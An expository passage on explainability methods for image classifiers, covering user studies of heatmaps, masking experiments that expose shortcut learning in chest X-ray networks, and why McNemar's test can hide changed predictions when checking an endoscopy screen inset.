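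People still have to interpret the results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), 1,150 participants used heatmaps to learn to predict image classifiers' decisions. How much the heatmaps helped varied widely between tasks. *Sparks of Explainability* adds that none of the faithfulness measures predicted which methods would be useful to people, so a method with a good deletion score still needs to be tested with users.

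Some shortcuts are easier to find without a heatmap. *Mask of truth* describes networks trained on PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays, that classified images better than chance even after researchers hid the clinically relevant region. Networks trained on full images even did better with this region hidden than with only this region visible. They must have used information from outside the region, though the outline of a hidden area can also reveal information such as the size of the heart.

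A user who already suspects that a network relies on a particular part of the image can cover only that part. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of endoscopy images, researchers suspected that networks were using a small inset on the screen. They blacked it out in every test image that contained it and compared the predictions before and after with McNemar's test, which checks whether more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If 30 answers changed in each direction, the test would find no difference, even though the inset had affected 60 predictions. To find out whether a network used the inset, researchers should also count every answer that changed.
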